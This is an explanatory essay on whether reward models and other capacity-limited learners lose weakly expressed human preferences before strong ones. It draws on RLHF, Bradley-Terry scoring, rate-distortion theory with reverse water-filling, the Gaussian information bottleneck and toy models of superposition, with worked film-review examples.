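# Do capacity-limited learners drop weakly expressed human values before strong ones?

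## What does it mean for a learner to drop a weakly expressed value?

Much of what a language model learns about human preferences comes from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use a large number of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. They then use the scores to train the language model. People disagree about what makes a response better, so the choices reflect many values, some strongly and some weakly.

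*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small example of this using film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and did not care about sentiment. A language model trained on both groups' choices together wrote highly positive text and ignored brevity completely.

Suppose a reward model learns from choices like these but lacks the capacity to store everything in them. It drops the preference for short reviews if it keeps no information about it while keeping the preference for positive ones nearly intact. Under uniform degradation, it would instead lose the same share of both preferences, leaving each one weaker. The film reviews look like a case of dropping, but Chakraborty and colleagues explain the result without assuming limited capacity, and several other causes can produce the same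 result.

### From choices to scores to behaviour

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response gets a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. When the gap is zero, people pick A half the time, and when it is 2.2, they pick A about nine times in ten. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to add a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the vector that the language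 model computes at the end of the text into a single number. Lambert writes that reward models "compress complex features in the data".

Suppose four annotators in five pick the more positive review 90% of the time and choose at random when reviews differ only in length. The fifth picks the shorter review 90% of the time and chooses at random when reviews differ only in sentiment. In their pooled choices, the more positive of two otherwise equal reviews wins 82% of the time, a score gap of about 1.5. The shorter of two otherwise equal reviews wins 58% of the time, a gap of about 0.32. A reward model with enough capacity and data would learn both gaps. Under dropping, the gap for sentiment stays near 1.5 and the gap for length goes to zero, so the model no longer favors the shorter review. Under uniform degradation, both gaps might halve, to 0.76 and 0.16, and the model would still rank the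 shorter review first.

Sentiment and length are the value components in this example, which are independent directions along which people's preferences vary. Real value components need not match any named trait. One might mix politeness, hedging and length in fixed proportions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the language model's weights to raise the scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The human choices affect this last step only through the scores, so it can't restore a value that the scores omit. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward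 model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Capacity is how much information a learner can store or pass on about what it learns from, measured in bits or dimensions. Developers often reduce it on purpose. In distillation, they train a student model, usually a smaller one, on a teacher model's outputs. Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that used newer forms of distillation. Pruning removes weights from a trained network, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits.

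Dropping is easiest to see in a system that people designed to do it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for compressing a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles, such as "select the more polite response". A language model proposes candidate principles, the procedure merges near-duplicates, and the model then applies each remaining principle to the data to see how many of the original choices it reproduces. The procedure discards any principle that bears on less than 10% of the comparisons and keeps the best few of the rest. A norm that matters in only one conversation in twenty is therefore left off the list, however well it predicts the choice in that conversation. But Findeis and colleagues set the 10% cutoff by hand, to avoid overly specific principles, so the method doesn't show whether a neural network would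 develop a cutoff on its own.

### Four ways to be weak

A value can be weakly expressed because few people hold it, because people rarely state it, because it seldom decides a comparison, or because people feel it only mildly. A value that is weak in one of these senses can be very strong in another.

A preference can be held by few people but held intensely. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. The majority gains a little, but the low-income students lose a great deal because they needed the information to work out how to pay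 for college.

A value can also be nearly universal yet rarely appear in a dataset. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of RLHF datasets, found that information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most represented values, while pro-democratic and prosocial values were underrepresented. This is probably weak evidence of how many annotators favour democracy, because people ask chatbots for facts, and few such conversations give anyone a reason to express a view on elections.

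A value can also be weakly expressed because it never affects which response people choose, even if everyone holds it and the prompts constantly call for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A learner may pick up coarse preferences about refusal or format from it, but not subtle truthfulness, because cruder differences already settle each comparison.

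Mild feeling differs from the other kinds of weak expression because a mild preference can produce a very strong signal in the data. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses differ by a single obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates strength of preference from how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the formula assigns the same score gap to the spelling error as to the dangerous advice.

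Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from annotators of how much they would pay for each improvement. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the annotators' choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test. Still, the gap should have been small if the choices already showed how strong the preferences were. Yet Lambert reports that developers who collect graded ratings mostly reduce them to chosen and rejected.

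A value therefore reaches the learner only as signal strength, which is how much the value component varies in the training data multiplied by how much the loss counts errors on it. The signal is weaker when few people hold the value, when they rarely mention it, or when it rarely decides their choices. Holding a value mildly weakens the signal only if it makes people choose inconsistently. If learners lose values in order of signal strength, that order may not match how much the values matter to anyone.

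### Where the question comes from

The expectation that weak components go first comes from the theory of lossy compression, which Claude Shannon founded. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, give the central definition. Let $X$ be the thing to compress, $Z$ the compressed version, and $d(X,Z)$ a measure of the error from using $Z$ in place of $X$. The rate-distortion function is

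$$R(D) = \min I(X;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D$$

Here $I(X;Z)$, called the rate, is the number of bits that $Z$ carries about $X$, and the distortion is the average error. The formula gives the fewest bits that keep the distortion below $D$. Someone has to choose $d$, and using more bits lowers the distortion only if they reduce errors that $d$ measures.

Their survey connects this mathematics to an older idea in psychology, Herbert Simon's "satisficing," in which a decision-maker with limited time and knowledge settles for good enough. Later researchers made the limit precise by treating a decision-maker as a communication channel that can carry only so many bits from what it observes to what it does. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) applied this limit to learning rather than acting. Their agent works out which lossy compression of its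 environment is worth learning, and learns only that.

Their motivating example is the closest precedent for the question about values. An agent faces $N$ separate decision problems at once, and the rewards in problem number $n$ can never exceed $1/n$. The first problem gives a reward of at most 1 at each step, and the hundredth at most 0.01. A standard algorithm keeps trying to learn all of them, however large $N$ is. An agent with limited capacity does better by learning only the first few. If the decision problems stand for values and the reward sizes for signal strength, this agent drops the weakly expressed values.

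In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that chose among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The agent was uncertain about all three rewards and received a penalty for every unit of information its choices used. When the penalty was small, it tried all three options. As the penalty rose, it dropped the worst option, then the middle one, and took only the best. At very high penalties, its choices depended less and less on its beliefs about the rewards, until it picked at random. The simulation therefore shows both patterns, with the lowest-reward options dropped first at moderate penalties and a general loss of distinction between options at extreme ones. However, the agent dropped actions, and an action with a low expected reward is a poor stand-in for a value that a minority holds.

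Some recent work applies the same mathematics to language models. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) treats a language model as a channel from prompts to answers and maximizes reward under a limit on the information the channel transmits, which is equivalent to a rate-distortion problem. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) treats alignment as communication between a person with little capacity and an AI with much more, so the bottleneck is on the human side. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) likewise models human feedback as a channel of limited capacity.

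None of these works shows that a reward model loses human values in order of their strength. That hypothesis assumes that human preferences have components of unequal signal strength and that learners have limited capacity. It then draws on a result called reverse water-filling, which shows that an optimal compressor, under assumptions that make the mathematics tractable, gives no bits to components below a threshold. Finally, it assumes that trained networks behave enough like optimal compressors for the result to carry over. This last step is the weakest, because gradient descent lowers a loss and isn't explicitly directed to find the best use of limited bits.

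The second part is also less certain than it sounds. *Semantic Rate-Distortion* notes that one choice between two responses conveys at most one bit. A million comparisons therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and a reward model with billions of weights has far more capacity than that. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data because they overfit. This doesn't settle the question, since storing labels is easier than learning a rule that works on new text. But it suggests looking for scarce capacity in the narrow internal vectors from which the model computes its score, in small students in distillation, and in heavily pruned or quantized networks.

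### Other ways to lose a value

The absence of a value from a trained model does not show why it is missing. The model may have had too little capacity, in which case a larger model trained on the same data with the same objective should learn the value.

A learner can also drop a value because it has too little data. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, fits separate reward models to different groups and then trains the language model for whichever group fares worst, so that the majority doesn't override the minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) nevertheless found that MaxMin-RLHF's results for a minority who liked concise reviews got worse as that minority's share of the data shrank, and fell well short of those of a model trained with the true preferences. A larger network would not fix this, because a few dozen comparisons are a poor basis for estimating a group's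 preferences. More comparisons from the same people would help.

A learner may also drop a value because training stopped too soon. A value that decides one comparison in a hundred contributes to few updates in a single pass over the data, so it may have barely changed the scores by the end. Training longer on the same data would distinguish this from a lack of capacity, at some risk of overfitting.

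The objective itself may average people together, which is how Chakraborty and colleagues explain the loss of brevity. They prove that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The resulting error for a group has a minimum that rises as its preferences differ more from everyone else's and falls as its share grows, and unlimited data does not remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that when a reward model cannot observe how annotators differ, its scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. Their proof assumes unlimited data and allows any scoring function, so the Pell Grant response loses even in a learner with infinite capacity. That learner has dropped nothing, because it has accurately recorded that most users prefer a different response.

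Finally, the labels may never have reflected the value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If annotators had no time to check facts, their choices may contain almost no information about accuracy beyond what sounds right. A bigger model or a longer training run cannot recover information that is missing from the data, and more labels from the same hurried annotators would not add it.

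## What does rate-distortion theory predict?

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) introduces the rate-distortion function with a code that compresses two fair coin flips to one bit. The code stores the first flip and uses it as the value of both when rebuilding the pair. The rate is half a bit per flip. The first flip is always right and the second is right half the time, so on average a quarter of the rebuilt flips are wrong, which is a distortion of 0.25.

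No one-bit code for two flips does better, but codes for longer sequences do. A code for $n$ flips with a rate of $R$ bits per flip has an encoder, which turns each sequence into one of $2^{nR}$ index numbers, and a decoder, which turns each number back into a sequence. As $n$ grows, the lowest rate that keeps the error at 0.25 falls toward 0.189 bits per flip, compared with 0.5 for the two-flip code.

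Shannon proved that this limit equals $R(D)$, the smallest mutual information $I(X;Z)$ that keeps the error within $D$. Anything $Z$ reveals about $X$ must pass through the encoder, so the mutual information measures how much the encoder has to transmit, while $D$ separately guarantees the accuracy. No code that keeps the error within $D$ can have a rate below $R(D)$, however complex it is. The curve is also convex, so the first bits reduce the error most and later ones reduce it less and less.

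### One preference

Suppose a film site gives each reader a number for how much they prefer positive reviews to negative ones. The numbers average zero and follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$. The site measures error as the squared difference between the true number and the rebuilt one. If it stores nothing, its best guess for every reader is the average, and the expected error is $\sigma^2$. To bring the error down to $D$, it needs

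$$R(D) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{bits per reader, for } D \le \sigma^2$$

The proof in Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a textbook chapter, is short. The information that $Z$ carries about $X$ is the uncertainty about $X$ without $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains with it, or $h(X) - h(X|Z)$, where $h$ stands for entropy. For someone who has $Z$, the only uncertain part of $X$ is the error $X - Z$, so the remaining uncertainty is at most $h(X-Z)$. Among all errors with an average square of $D$, a Gaussian error has the highest entropy, $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D)$. Therefore

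$$I(X;Z) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

A code reaches this bound if its errors are Gaussian and independent of $Z$. Solving for the error gives $D = \sigma^2 2^{-2R}$, so each extra bit divides the error by four. With one bit per reader, the site loses 25% of the variance.

The rebuilt numbers are less spread out than the originals, with a variance of $\sigma^2 - D$. A reader whose true number is 1 gets a rebuilt number that averages $1 - D/\sigma^2$. One bit therefore shrinks the differences between readers by a quarter on average, and zero bits shrink them to nothing. So a code that drops a component assigns every reader the average preference rather than setting the preference to zero. If all readers hold a preference to the same degree, it has no variance, and the code reproduces it perfectly using no bits.

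### Four preferences and a limited number of bits

Now suppose the site tracks four independent preferences. Across readers, the variance is 8 for sentiment, 4 for formality, 1 for humor, and 0.25 for spoiler warnings. If $D_i$ is the error allowed on preference $i$, the total number of bits needed is the sum of $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma_i^2/D_i)$. The goal is to minimize this sum for a given total error.

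Cover and Thomas solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on each unit of error. In natural logarithms, the quantity to minimize is

$$J = \sum_i \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i} + \lambda\sum_i D_i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $D_i$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{2D_i} + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

The variance has disappeared from the answer, so every preference should have the same error. This can't always hold, because the site never needs to accept an error larger than $\sigma_i^2$, which it gets for free by guessing the average. If $1/(2\lambda)$ is above a preference's variance, the best choice is to spend nothing on that preference. With $\theta$ for $1/(2\lambda)$, the full solution is

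$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\left(0, \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right)$$

This is reverse water-filling, where $\theta$ is the water level. Only the preferences with variance above $\theta$ get bits.

The same solution follows from giving each small fraction of a bit to the preference where it removes the most error. Error falls by a factor of four per bit, so a little extra capacity removes error in proportion to how much is left, and the next fraction should always go to the preference with the largest remaining error. Sentiment alone gets the first half bit, which lowers its error from 8 to 4. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that at very low rates only the components with the largest variance get any bits. After the first half bit, sentiment and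 formality share the bits until both have an error of 1, at a total of 2.5 bits, and humor joins them. Spoiler warnings get bits only after the total passes 5.5.

| Bits per reader | Water level | Sentiment retained (variance 8) | Formality retained (4) | Humor retained (1) | Spoiler warnings retained (0.25) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 94% | 87.5% | 50% | 0 | 1.75 |
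| 7.5 | 0.125 | 98% | 97% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.5 |

Under uniform degradation, the site would give each preference the same number of bits. With 4 bits in total, each preference would get one bit and retain 75%, and the total squared error would be 3.31, almost twice the optimum of 1.75. The site would need about 5.8 bits to reach 1.75 with equal shares.

The theorem predicts both blurring and dropping. Preferences with variance above the water level all have the same absolute error, so those with less variance lose a larger share of it. Preferences below the water level are dropped. At 4 bits, sentiment loses 6% of its variance, formality 12.5% and humor 50%.

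A preference is dropped only at the end of this gradual loss, and one just above the water level is already almost absent. At 2.6 bits the site would retain less than 5% of the variance in humor. So the theorem is compatible with an experiment that finds a weak value badly blurred but still detectable in a small model. A better test is to compare the share of variance that each component loses. A component with a quarter of another's variance should lose four times the share, until it is lost completely.

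### A view that one reader in ten holds

Many values look more like a yes or a no than like a position on a scale. Suppose 10% of readers hold some view, and the site records for each reader whether they hold it. The error is now the share of readers whose record is wrong. The uncertainty about a yes/no answer with probability $p$ is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the rate-distortion function is

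$$R(D) = h(0.1) - h(D) \quad \text{for } D < 0.1$$

The reasoning resembles the Gaussian proof. Without a record, the uncertainty is $h(0.1)$, or 0.47 bits per reader. If the record is wrong for a share $D$ of readers, the remaining uncertainty is at most $h(D)$, so the record must contain at least $h(0.1) - h(D)$ bits per reader. A perfect record needs the full 0.47 bits, and allowing errors on 5% of readers reduces this to 0.18.

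Cover and Thomas also show that the optimal code gives the rarer answer $(p - D)/(1 - 2D)$ of the time. With a tolerated error of 0.05, this is about 5.6%, so the view appears in the records a little over half as often as in the population. With a tolerated error of 0.1 or more, it never appears, because writing "no" for everyone is wrong only 10% of the time and takes no bits.

The errors also fall almost entirely on the people who hold the view. In the optimal code with a tolerated error of 0.05, each recorded "yes" is correct 95% of the time. Readers who hold the view and are recorded as "yes" therefore make up 5.3% of all readers. Another 4.7% hold the view but are recorded as "no", and only 0.3% are wrongly recorded as "yes". Overall accuracy is 95%, but the error rate is 47% for the minority who hold the view and 0.3% for everyone else.

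A code for a single yes/no view stops recording it only when no bits are available. When several views share the same bits, the threshold for recording a view can be above zero. The multiplier argument gives a rule like the earlier one, in which every view has the same error rate until that rate reaches the share of people who hold the view, and the code then ignores that view. Suppose 40% of the site's readers hold a second, unrelated view. The optimal code ignores the 10% view until it has reduced errors on the 40% view to one reader in ten, which takes about half a bit per reader.

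### Errors that count more than others

So far an error has cost the same whichever preference it affected. Now let the loss multiply the error on preference $i$ by a weight $w_i$. The derivative becomes $-1/(2D_i) + \lambda w_i = 0$, so the optimal error is $\theta/w_i$, and the code keeps a preference if

$$w_i\sigma_i^2 > \theta$$

The product on the left is the signal strength. A large enough weight on spoiler warnings would raise their signal strength above the water level. Whoever writes the loss therefore partly determines the order in which values disappear, even when the preferences stay fixed.

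*High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) applies this weighted version to the weights of language models. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Quantization error in the matrix matters only as far as it changes the layer's output, so the loss it causes depends on how strongly the inputs vary in the affected direction. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy model the matrix entries as Gaussian with equal variances, so the loss weights alone determine the order in which directions are dropped. The optimal allocation gives no bits to directions below the water level, and the quantized matrix is zero in those directions.

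In the earlier film review example, the score gaps were about 1.5 for sentiment and 0.32 for length, a ratio of less than five to one. Variance depends on the square of the gap, so if reviews vary as much in length as in sentiment, the variances of the two contributions to the score have a ratio of about 22 to 1. A code that had to reconstruct both contributions would assign no bits to length until it had assigned about 2.2 bits to sentiment.

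Reward models are trained with a logarithmic loss instead of a squared error, which slightly favors weak preferences. A small error $\varepsilon$ in a score gap raises the expected loss by about $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is the true probability of choosing one response over the other. The loss therefore behaves like a squared error with weight $p(1-p)$. That weight is 0.25 when people split evenly and 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, so the same error adds nearly three times as much loss when people split evenly. Forgetting sentiment altogether adds 0.32 bits of loss to each comparison that depends on sentiment, while forgetting length adds 0.019 bits to each comparison that depends on length. The ratio is 17 to 1, compared with 22 to 1 under plain squared error.

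### Preferences that go together

The four preferences in the main example were independent, but real preferences rarely are. For correlated Gaussian preferences, the code first finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the mixtures of preferences that vary independently of each other. It then applies reverse water-filling to the variances of these mixtures. Because the code keeps or drops mixtures rather than individual preferences, it can keep part of a named value and lose the rest.

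Suppose the site has one bit per reader, formality has a variance of 4, and correct grammar has a variance of 1. If the two are independent, formality gets the whole bit and retains 75% of its variance, while grammar retains none. If their correlation is 0.8, the two mixtures have variances of about 4.7 and 0.3, and the whole bit goes to the larger one. That mixture is mostly formality but includes some grammar, so formality retains 74% of its variance and grammar retains 56%.

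The code stores a single number for each reader and rebuilds both preferences from it, so it keeps only the part of the grammar preference that correlates with formality. A reader who likes casual reviews with perfect grammar differs from other readers mainly along the smaller mixture, which the code has dropped, so the site will probably treat this reader as someone who doesn't care about grammar. A test that measures how well a model has learned one value at a time could miss this loss completely. The loss most affects people with an unusual combination of values, whether or not each value is common by itself.

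### Rare groups

The distribution of a population with a distinct minority may have two peaks, unlike a Gaussian. Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, study sources made of several Gaussian groups, each with its own mean and variance. No closed formula is known for the rate-distortion function of such a mixture, but they prove bounds on it.

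Suppose first that the encoder and the decoder both know which group each reader belongs to. The best error within group $k$ is then $\min(\theta, \sigma_k^2)$, where the water level $\theta$ is the same for every group. This error doesn't depend on the group's size. A group with 1% of the readers contributes only 1% of the average error, but the site also uses bits on it only 1% of the time, so the two effects cancel. If the readers in a small group disagree among themselves as much as those in a large one, the code preserves their differences equally well.

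However, the decoder must also receive a label for each reader's group. Wang and Gündüz show that this label requires at most $I(X;T)$ bits per reader, where $T$ is the group. For a group with 10% of the population, that is at most 0.47 bits. Their scheme sends the label and then codes each group separately. They prove that it is optimal when the water level is below every variance in every group, a range in which the code drops nothing. At lower capacities, where dropping would begin, the scheme is not guaranteed to be optimal, and it fails when the budget is smaller than the number of bits the label requires.

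For the lowest rates, Wang and Gündüz prove a result that favors small groups more than reverse water-filling would. The value of the first bits depends on a quantity called a sub-Gaussian proxy, which equals the variance for a Gaussian source but gives more weight to rare extremes. For two tight groups a distance $\Delta$ apart, one of them with 10% of the readers, the variance between the groups is $0.09\Delta^2$, while the proxy is about $0.18\Delta^2$. The first bits are therefore about twice as effective at separating the groups as they would be on a Gaussian preference of the same variance. Their best use is to flag a few readers who almost certainly belong to the minority.

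The analysis so far assumes that the site uses new bits each time it describes a reader. A trained network stores its weights once and uses them on every prompt, so a rule takes up the same space however rarely it is needed. In Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's setting, a direction that matters in only 1% of inputs has a hundredth of the loss weight of an equally large direction that matters in all of them, but each bit of precision takes up the same space. The rare direction therefore gets no bits until the common one has about 3.3. Whether rarity leads to dropping thus depends on where capacity is scarce. Rarity should matter a great deal for the weights of a small or heavily quantized model, and less for the internal vector from which a reward model computes a score, because that vector carries new information for every text.

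### Compressing what predicts a choice

Rebuilding everything about a person or a text is a strange goal for a reward model, which only needs to predict which response people prefer. The information bottleneck is a variant of rate-distortion theory for this kind of task. It compresses a source $X$, such as the features of a response, into a representation $Z$ that should reveal as much as possible about a second variable $Y$, such as the rating people give it. The representation minimizes

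$$I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;Y)$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on predicting $Y$ and less on saving bits.

This problem is hard in general, but Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved it exactly for the case in which $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. The best representation takes certain directions in $X$, scales them and adds noise. Let $\rho_i^2$ be the share of the variance in direction $i$ that $Y$ accounts for. The optimal representation includes the direction only if

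$$\beta > \frac{1}{\rho_i^2}$$

In one of their examples, $Y$ accounts for 5% of the variance in the most relevant direction, so the threshold is 20 and the best representation at $\beta = 15$ contains nothing. Another example has four directions with shares of 90%, 50%, 30% and 10%. By their formula for the information in $Z$, the 50% direction enters when the representation carries 1.6 bits about $X$, the 30% direction at 2.8 bits and the 10% direction at 5.7. Each direction's coefficient starts at zero and grows as capacity rises, so here too a newly included component is barely present at first.

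The thresholds look like those of reverse water-filling, and *On Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives the solution in water-filling form. But the order of the components can be completely different. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, make this easy to see by first rescaling $X$ so that it varies equally in every direction. With a given amount of noise, every direction then takes the same number of bits to encode, and the directions differ only in how much information each carries about $Y$.

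For a reward model, a value's signal strength depends on how well it predicts people's judgments in the training data. If ratings don't depend on response length, for example, the optimal representation leaves length out at any capacity, even if responses vary widely in length. A subtle sign of dishonesty that varies little can still enter the representation early as capacity grows if it strongly predicts the ratings.

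### Optimal codes and trained networks

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) models consumers, deep networks and reinforcement learners as channels that divide a limited number of bits by reverse water-filling. Bhandari presents this as a shared way of modelling them, not as evidence that a particular network divides its capacity this way, and there are several reasons why one might not.

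The theorem describes codes that compress long blocks of samples together. With one bit per sample, a code that compresses each Gaussian number separately can only record whether the number is above or below average. Cover and Thomas calculate that this leaves 36% of the variance as error, compared with 25% for the best code for long blocks. According to Krishnamachari, a block of $n$ samples needs extra rate, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A reward model has to score each response as it arrives, so it is not obvious what the block would be.

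The theorem also assumes that the source's distribution is known when the encoder and decoder are designed. A learner has to estimate the distribution from its training data, and its estimates are least accurate for the components that appear least often. It could therefore underestimate or overestimate a rare component's variance and give it too few or too many bits.

The measure of error also matters. Cover and Thomas point out that their theory does not directly cover a loss based on the largest error in a sequence instead of the average. Averaging allows a code to lose spoiler warnings completely in exchange for accuracy on sentiment. Other requirements can remove the threshold altogether. For example, when the output has to match the distribution of the source, Qian and colleagues find that every component gets some bits.

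A more basic difficulty is that $R(D)$ is a limit on the total error, and a network can come close to that limit without using the optimal allocation. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy discuss a random code whose decoder isn't given which directions matter. It needs at most 0.11 bits per component more than the optimum. Yet every component with any signal adds a nonzero term to its rate, equal to $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\lambda_i T)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the signal strength of component $i$ and $T$ rises with capacity.

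GPTQ, a common algorithm for quantizing language models, gives every entry the same number of bits. On Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found that GPTQ with a random rotation came within 0.1 bit of WaterSIC, which varies the number of bits. That comparison concerns high rates, where even the optimal code drops nothing, so it shows only that equal allocation can lose little when capacity is plentiful.

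When capacity is tight, dropping a weak preference may reduce the total error only slightly, as the four film preferences show. Suppose the site adds the same amount of random noise to all four numbers and then makes the best estimate of each from its noisy version. The rate and error of this scheme follow the same formula as those of the random code. With 4 bits per reader, it retains 92% of sentiment, 85% of formality, 58% of humor and 26% of spoiler warnings. Its total error is 1.87, about 7% more than the 1.75 of reverse water-filling, the optimal code, which drops spoiler warnings completely.

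## Do neural networks divide limited capacity by a threshold?

An optimal code drops its weakest components, but a slightly worse code can keep them all, so the mathematics of compression doesn't determine what a trained network will do. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out how a small network would divide its capacity if training found the lowest possible loss. They wanted to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. A feature is any property of the input, such as a hedge, an insult or a French word, and a value component would also be a feature.

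### Fractions of a dimension

Inside a network, each feature has a vector in a space with $D$ dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, the vectors can't all be at right angles, and a later layer that reads one feature also picks up some of the others. Scherlis and colleagues measure the capacity of feature $i$, whose vector is $W_i$, as a fraction of a dimension:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

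A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features with opposite vectors of equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each, and a feature with no vector has a capacity of 0. The total capacity of all features can't exceed $D$. If the features are independent and have equal variance, $C_i$ is also the share of the variance in the reading that comes from feature $i$ itself. If a feature's capacity is 1/3, the other two thirds of the variance is interference from other features.

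At the lowest loss, extra capacity has the same marginal benefit for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from a feature that benefits less to one that benefits more would lower the loss further. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit, because it can't use any more capacity. A feature with no capacity has a lower marginal benefit, because even the first small amount would reduce the loss more elsewhere. Reverse water-filling follows the same rule with bits instead of dimensions, except that a component can always use another bit.

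To get an exact formula, Scherlis and colleagues analyzed a network that has to predict

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

from independent features $x_i$ with a variance of 1. The number $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, so it can't compute every term exactly. The best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

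The multiplier $\lambda$ falls as the network gets more dimensions. The kurtosis $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large.

For $k = 9$ the formula becomes $\frac{4}{3}\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{3}$. The network does not represent a feature whose importance is below a quarter of $\lambda$. At half of $\lambda$, the feature gets a third of a dimension, and the network's coefficient for it is two thirds of the true one. At $\lambda$ or above, it gets a whole dimension and the correct coefficient. As with reverse water-filling, a feature just above the cutoff gets very little capacity.

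How unimportant a feature must be before the network ignores it depends on the features it competes with. Suppose six features compete for three dimensions, again with $k = 9$, and five of them are equally important. The network ignores the sixth if its importance is below about 36% of the others' and gives it a dimension of its own if its importance is above about 180%. Between those thresholds, the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others.

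If the kurtosis $k$ is 3 or less, no features share a dimension. The $D$ most important features get one dimension each, and the rest get none. Gaussian features have a kurtosis of 3, so this network would drop the less important ones completely. The formula gives a different result for rarer features.

### Why rare features can share

Suppose a feature appears in a share $p$ of inputs and, when present, takes values spread evenly around zero. Its kurtosis is then $1.8/p$, so a kurtosis of 9 means the feature appears in one input in five. If each of the six features in the example appeared in only one input in fifty, their kurtosis would be 90, and the sixth would keep some capacity unless its importance fell below 4% of the others'.

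Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already shown why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and the predecessor of the capacity theory. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and rebuild the list on the other side. If the layer had *n* dimensions, purely linear networks kept the *n* most important features and ignored the rest. Networks with a ReLU at the output, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, did the same when features were common. When features were rare, these networks kept more features than the layer had dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

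The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, the ReLU sets the negative output for the second to zero, so both features are reconstructed correctly. Errors arise only when both features are present. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, that happens in 0.25% of inputs, whereas ignoring one feature would cause an error in 5%.

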